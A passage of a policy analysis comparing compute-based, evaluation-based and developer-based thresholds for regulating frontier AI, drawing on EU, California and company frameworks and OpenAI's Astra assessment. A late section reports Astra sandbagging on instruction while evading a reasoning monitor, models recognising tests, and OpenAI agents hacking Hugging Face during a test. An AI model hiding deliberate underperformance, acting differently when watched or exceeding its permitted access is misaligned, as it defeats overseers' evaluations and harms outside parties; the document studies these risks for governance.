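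The first version of the chip rule applied only to chips that also had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower connections, which it could sell to China. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection test. It also added a limit on performance per unit of chip area, partly to stop buyers from replacing one large restricted chip with several small unrestricted ones, the same clustering problem that had come up in GAO's report more than twenty years earlier.

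### How many models each design would cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compared fixed and frontier-relative thresholds for AI. They forecast, with 90% confidence, that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They expected the number of models crossing each fixed threshold to rise each year. By contrast, their median forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date was 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

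Later counts are broadly consistent with the fixed-threshold forecasts. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. The total would need to grow by about 42% a year to reach the bottom of the forecast range and 94% a year to reach the top. For 10^26, Epoch AI projects about 30 models at the start of 2027 and 200 at the start of 2030. Steady growth between those dates would give about 106 at the end of 2028, well inside Kumar and Manning's range.

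However, agreement between two forecasts is weaker evidence than an actual count. Both forecasts also depend on outside estimates of compute, which were apparently too high for Anthropic's models.

A steady 14 to 16 models a year would suit a regulator with limited staff. But the relative threshold depends on a single company's largest run. If that run rises from 5 × 10^26 operations to 2 × 10^27, a threshold at a tenth of it rises from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and a rival's planned model of 10^26 operations is no longer subject to any duties. If the leading company keeps the size of that run secret, its rivals can't tell where the threshold is.

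### Pressure to raise and to lower the same figure

A fixed compute threshold becomes both too strict and too lax over time. If a developer's largest run uses 10^25 operations today and its runs grow fivefold a year, the developer will cross 10^26 in about 17 months. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 25 months. Regulators therefore have a reason to raise the threshold as it covers more models, and a reason to lower it as capable models fall below it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it, but regulators would still have to decide which reason should prevail.

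The EU has the strongest revision power. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The Commission is meant to do this when the thresholds need to change to "reflect the state of the art", and the article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as developments that might require it. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower the threshold, because a smaller training run can then reach a given capability, while cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise it, because more developers then exceed it.

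The dispute in 2026 was mainly about the second problem. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update a threshold dating from 2023, and called this a test of whether the rules could keep up with the market and remain predictable. But raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The Commission could still designate those models individually, an option that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts with the American approach. An error in the European threshold is therefore easier to repair than one in an American law.

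California's yearly review is weaker. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change those definitions. The law requires the department to prefer definitions that let developers know before training whether they will be covered. That favours compute over test scores, even if the department concludes that compute has become a poor guide to capability. According to the Governor of California, the state's November 2026 recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would limit how developers use a model, whatever its training compute.

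Anthropic wants the American threshold of 10^26 operations lowered. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said that the company had described that figure as a starting point when it supported SB 53. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, provided the developer also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

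The company test keeps out most of the extra developers that a lower figure would bring in. It also exempts a small company that trains a model with 10^26 operations, though SB 53 would cover that company today. This exemption matters more as training gets cheaper, because a company will need less money to build a dangerous model.

Anthropic's framework would adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation, but not the threshold of 10^25 operations for algorithmic progress. Instead, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

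The framework also contains a relative threshold, which would require a covered developer to publish a system card (a document describing a model's tests and safeguards) whenever it releases a model "materially more capable" than its previous ones in any of four risk categories. Suppose "materially" means five points on some test. A developer could release ten models, each two points better than the last, and gain 20 points without triggering the requirement. Anthropic's proposal partly guards against this by also requiring a report on the developer's overall risks every six months.

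### Limits relative to people

Most of these thresholds determine who has to report, test or apply for a licence. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, October 2026) describes an emerging push for something more restrictive, a limit on how intelligent a model may be. The idea was a major topic at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first limits would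 depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They argued for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had hurt its competitive position. The lack of specified penalties is a serious gap because a company that ignored the limit would gain the advantage they are worried about.

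In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if the safeguards are demanding and an independent party judges them, since a developer that failed would have to stop. The lack of independent judges may be the easiest gap to fill. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who could test models before release.

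"Relative to people" is harder to define. OpenAI suggests perplexity as the shared measure and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ", but perplexity has no useful human reference point. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. AI therefore passed human ability on that measure years ago, but passing that level did not indicate whether people could control it. Measures based on human working time or cost provide a better comparison, though they cover only tasks that people can complete and someone can grade.

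The proposal also doesn't specify which people to compare models with. They could be average adults, the best experts in each field or a company of 10,000 people. A model may already be far better than the best expert at one task and worse than the average adult at another, so a single limit would again require weighting the tasks.

Whether those people may use AI matters even more. Suppose the limit is 10 points above human performance, and an expert scores 60 on a test alone and 85 with current AI tools. A new model that scores 90 would exceed a limit of 70 based on unaided experts but not a limit of 95 based on experts with tools. If its release then raised the experts' score with tools to 92, the limit would rise to 102, which would allow a stronger model that could raise it again. A limit that rises with human ability would therefore have to exclude gains from the models it is meant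 to restrict.

Altman and Brockman's interest in monitoring suggests a more workable comparison, between what a model can do and what its overseers can detect. Testers could plant known sabotage in a model's work and measure how much reviewers find. A limit might apply once reviewers miss more than, say, 5% of the sabotage. Reviewers would need AI help to get through all the work, so the test would also have to check whether that help is reliable.

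## Compute-based and evaluation-based thresholds compared

A limit based on how much sabotage reviewers miss would be an evaluation-based threshold, because it depends on how a finished system performs in tests. The California and New York laws instead determine which models they cover by training compute. Developers' safety policies rely mainly on evaluations, and GovAI notes that these policies were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

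### Cutoffs for single abilities

Company policies usually set a separate cutoff for each dangerous ability, which avoids having to weigh abilities such as biology and coding against each other. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two cutoffs for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new type of weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists. Another cutoff covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

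OpenAI has two levels for each ability, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could create new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for High models, and also during development for Critical models. In biology, the two levels roughly match Anthropic's two cutoffs.

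Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, along with lower levels for less severe risks. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the critical level if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google also sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

Measuring "additional" harm requires a baseline. Google compares with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's higher weapons cutoff suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. An old baseline matters because a company could otherwise release a series of models, each adding little to the one before, and never reach the cutoff. Google's cutoff is therefore fixed, but when Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers whether another company already offers a similar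 model with weaker safeguards.

These definitions don't include test scores. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google expects that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### European tests of capability

The 10^25 figure in Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates only a presumption. A model can also qualify through "indicators and benchmarks", or the Commission can designate it using the criteria in Annex XIII. The annex lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. It doesn't weight these criteria, so the Commission has to judge how much each one matters.

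In October 2025, the European Commission (2025) published six outside studies on how to classify models. One proposes using a model's number of users as an indicator, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A mediocre model with 100 million users could do widespread harm that no capability test would predict.

Another of the six puts the capability route into numbers. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, used principal component analysis to derive weights for four public benchmarks:

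| Benchmark | Subject | Weight | Invented model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 | 70% |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 | 45% |
| MATH level 5 | Mathematics | 2.30 | 60% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 | 85% |

A model's score is the weighted sum of its four results, minus 5.25. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the study's example of a reference model, scores 0.99. The invented model scores 1.10 and would count as having high-impact capabilities. If its result on the science questions were four percentage points lower, it would score 0.97 and fall below the threshold.

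Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. They also recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, so the threshold would keep up with the most advanced models. This suits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to those models. However, the weights reflect how scores vary together, not how much harm each ability could do.

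The EU's July 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through a full risk assessment. For example, the developer may not need to arrange an independent evaluation. Broadly, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The developer must also know the reference model well, so the reference will usually be one of the developer's own models.

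This is a dominance test, like the one in the first draft of SB 1047, but it uses benchmarks relevant to the particular risk instead of general ones. A smaller version of an existing model will often pass, but a new flagship model that is better at almost anything relevant will need the full assessment.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general instruction.

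On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It then paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. On 1 September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, and two days later released it with additional safeguards.

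OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the material in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws. In tests by OpenAI's experts, it also found ways to break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, ran further tests.

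The previously unknown flaws are the most convincing evidence, because Astra couldn't have memorised them. But a few successes against browsers and an operating system don't clearly amount to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to use its judgement. The decision was costly for the company, which makes it more credible. In a closer case, the same costs might lead a company to decide the other way.

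The biology results show that scoring can determine whether a system reaches a cutoff. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's cutoff of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and if each refusal counts as a correct answer, its score rises to 90%. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology. It decided against Critical because Astra fell short of the cutoffs on all four relevant tests. OpenAI had set three of those cutoffs partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing the cutoffs was difficult.

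### Timing, checking and cost

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the European threshold or expecting to meet it. A study on compute in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes requiring developers to give notice when they commit resources to pretraining.

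An evaluation-based threshold can't apply until there is a model to test. OpenAI's first public warning about Astra came 27 days before release, when the company was already using the model internally. A rule triggered by such results would take effect too late to protect the model's weights during training. Testing intermediate versions, which Google's framework provides for, would produce results earlier, but still not before training starts.

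Outsiders can check a model's compute if they can get the cloud provider's records. Checking an evaluation requires access to the model, enough time and relevant expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed whether Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but had too little time to complete the tests in which the model acts on its own. Results also depend on which version of a model the evaluators receive. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests, which gives a better measure of what the model can do.

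Compute is also much cheaper to measure. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest avoiding benchmarks that cost more than $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days. Tests for dangerous abilities can cost far more, because experts have to write new questions when models have seen the old ones or get nearly all of them right. For Astra alone, OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests that had become too easy and was considering retiring two biology tests.

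### Certainty against relevance

With a compute threshold, a developer can tell fairly clearly whether the law applies, apart from disputes over which operations to count. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying paper, supports using compute for now as an imperfect measure. It argues that relying entirely on benchmarks would leave developers without legal certainty, because benchmarks become too easy and go out of use quickly, and there is no standard way to run them.

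Definitions based on harm are even less precise. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks vague. A court applying the Critical threshold would have to decide how many systems are "many" and how much protection makes a system "hardened". A law could avoid this vagueness by naming a test and a passing score, but the score would become less informative as models improved and test questions leaked.

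The main advantage of evaluations is that they measure something closer to the risk. They showed that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks but only High for biology, which a count of operations could not have done. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) also criticises compute thresholds for departing from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should apply regardless of the technology used. A developer that reached the same ability with less compute would face different duties.

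Even so, evaluations measure only proxies for harm. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model predicts mutations in viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI chose the test because predicting how viruses evolve could help someone design a pathogen, but a high score doesn't prove that a model could help with that.

### Why companies distort what the law measures

Economists call a rule attribute-based if a company's duties depend on a feature other than the one the rule is meant to change. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee (2018) studied an example in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*. Japan set easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, with the target dropping in steps as weight increased. A manufacturer could therefore get an easier target by making a car slightly heavier, even though the rule was meant to save fuel and the extra weight made the car use more. Ito and Sallee estimated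 that manufacturers had added an average of 110 kilograms to about 10% of cars.

A developer will change the regulated feature whenever doing so costs less than the duty it avoids. Suppose that crossing 10^26 operations costs a developer $15 million in testing and delays, and that each 1% cut in training compute costs it $1 million in lost sales, net of savings on computing. The developer will accept a cut of up to 15%, so any run planned at 1 to 1.18 × 10^26 operations will end up just below the threshold. If the duty costs $1.5 million, the developer will accept a cut of up to only 1.5%. Light duties therefore distort developers' decisions less, which is another reason to attach only light duties to compute.

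Cutting compute by 15% would leave the model almost as capable, so the developer would escape the duty without reducing the risk much. The best feature to regulate is one that a developer can't change much without also changing the risk. By that standard, prediction loss is an even worse choice than compute.

Ito and Sallee detected the distortion by looking for unusually large numbers of cars just above each weight step. Regulators could look for a similar cluster of models just below 10^26 operations, but most developers keep their totals secret. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than that, but this is weak evidence of avoidance because many used considerably less and the company wants a lower threshold. Nvidia's A800 chip, which had slower connections than the restricted A100, is a clearer example of a product designed to fall outside a rule.

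### Low scores and leaked tests

Under an evaluation-based threshold, a developer can avoid duties by getting a lower score. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because a low score makes a product look weak. This is reasonable for mathematics or coding, where customers care about the results. But few customers would mind if a model scored badly on a test of how to make a pathogen, so reputation is a weaker deterrent on the tests that matter most for safety.

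Testing in stages makes low scores even more useful to a developer. Under Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal, a model that scored 64% on MMLU-Pro could be exempt from all further tests. They suggest that regulators specify exactly how to run each test and keep some questions secret. Developers would not be allowed to train on the test questions to raise or lower a score. If the regulator got a substantially higher score with the same method, the regulator's result would replace the developer's.

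Training on test material usually raises a score, as may have happened with Astra's 100%. Under a threshold, this would probably cause a false alarm, but leaks can also lead a regulator to dismiss a high score that reflects real ability. The best way to distinguish inflated scores from real ability is to write new questions, as OpenAI did.

A low score can also occur without any intent to deceive. Astra's 63% on the laboratory test fell below the cutoff because OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous questions. A user who bypassed the refusals would have access to more ability than the score reflects. A legal test of capability should therefore use a version of the model without this training, or at least count refusals as correct answers.

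### Models that underperform or notice tests

A model might also underperform on its own initiative, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether it could detect this by telling Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitoring program that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol.

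OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret. The experiment shows only that Astra can hide underperformance, not that it tends to, because it was following instructions. Still, developers can no longer assume that a model's written reasoning would show when a low score is deliberate.

A system that recognises a test can also behave better during the test than afterwards. In 2015, US regulators discovered that Volkswagen had programmed some of its diesel cars to limit their pollution fully only during laboratory tests. AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. In a 2025 study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini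 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being tested as a limitation of its 2026 results on how Astra behaves. Models can also pick up clues that a test's designers didn't intend to give. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, some early versions of Astra inferred from the name of a software setting that each question had only one right answer.

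A model's awareness that it is being tested is probably a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of capability. A model may have learned that behaving well in tests is rewarded, but training has usually rewarded it for correct answers. Capability tests could become less reliable if models learned that high scores on dangerous tasks led to restrictions. Training compute avoids this problem because a model can't change the number of operations its developer used to train it.

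### Filtering by compute, then testing

Heim and Koessler, as well as Transformer, recommend a two-stage rule that uses compute to select which models to test. An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a compute threshold flags 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. If a test then classifies each flagged model correctly 90% of the time, it catches on average 7.2 of the 8 dangerous models and wrongly flags 2.2 of the 22 harmless ones.

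Testing all 100 models would catch 9 of the 10 dangerous ones but wrongly flag 9 of the 90 harmless ones. If each test costs $500,000, testing everything costs $50 million and the two-stage rule costs $15 million. Spending the extra $35 million would catch 1.8 more dangerous models, at about $19 million each, and produce 6.8 more false alarms. This may be worth the money if a single missed model could cause a catastrophe, but it would be very hard on small developers, who would pay for most of the extra tests.

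A better compromise may be to run a cheap benchmark on models below the compute threshold. If it flags 10 of the 70 remaining models, including 1 of the 2 dangerous ones, the regulator can give those 10 the full test as well.

| Rule | Full tests | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Cost of full tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, then test | 30 | 7.2 | 2.2 | $15 million |
| Compute or cheap benchmark, then test | 40 | 8.1 | 3.1 | $20 million |
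| Test every model | 100 | 9 | 9 | $50 million |

The results depend on how well each stage works. If more efficient training put only 5 of the 10 dangerous models above the compute threshold, the basic two-stage rule would catch 4.5, a problem that a better filter can solve. If dangerous models underperformed so that the full test caught only half of them, the rule would catch 4. Even testing every model would catch only 5, so solving this problem requires a better test.

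A recital of the EU AI Act calls for benchmarks and indicators of capability to supplement the compute threshold. The "similar performance" clause in the first draft of SB 1047 had the same purpose.

### Regulating developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed attaching duties to large developers instead of individual models. A law might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Auditors already know how to check spending, and the figure doesn't depend on how developers train their models. The paper's main argument is that many risks come from how a company operates, including how well it protects its models and what it lets them do internally.

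OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this argument. Its agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. Afterwards, the company tightened security across its frontier research and required monitoring of all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. A rule that applied only to the release of a particular model would not have covered these problems. Anthropic's policy also favours letting outside bodies decide which developers must analyse their risks, and would allow one analysis to cover many models.

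The most serious objection to a spending threshold is that a small company could build a dangerous model while staying below it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) warned that efficient training and distillation were undermining the EU's compute threshold, and both also make it cheaper for a small company to catch up. A spending threshold can also cover the wrong companies, since a carmaker might spend billions on self-driving software without training anything that could help a terrorist.

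Companies can also distort spending figures by moving researchers into a subsidiary or relabeling their work. California's SB 53 guards against the first tactic by including a developer's affiliates when measuring its revenue. However a law determines which companies it covers, someone still has to test their models to decide which safeguards each model needs.

How a law combines company size with compute matters as much as where it sets the two thresholds. Anthropic proposes covering only developers above both. Covering developers above either one would include small companies that use a lot of compute, but also the carmaker. Including the carmaker unnecessarily would do little harm if the first duty is only to file a short report.

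### Matching the measure to the question

The three questions behind "more capable" require different combinations of these measures. A rough measure is enough to decide whether a developer or model belongs to the frontier, because the duties are mainly to report and test. A law could cover anyone who passes either a compute threshold, which would give early notice, or a spending threshold. It could also use a cheap benchmark to find strong models from efficient newcomers that fall below both thresholds.

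Judging whether a model is dangerous requires evaluating each ability separately, using new questions, outside testers and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Compute and company size should determine only which developers must have their models tested and which precautions apply until the results arrive. If the tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, the regulator could require the safeguards anyway, just as OpenAI applied safeguards to Astra in August before it had reached a conclusion.

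Compute isn't enough to determine whether one system is better overall than another, because developers differ too much in what they achieve with the same number of operations. An overall comparison requires an index of test results with fixed weights, and the same testers should run both systems with the same budgets. If a regulator only needs to know whether a new model adds risk compared with one it has already assessed, the comparison in the EU's code of practice is simpler because it doesn't use weights. When the two models' results are mixed, the developer has to carry out a full assessment.
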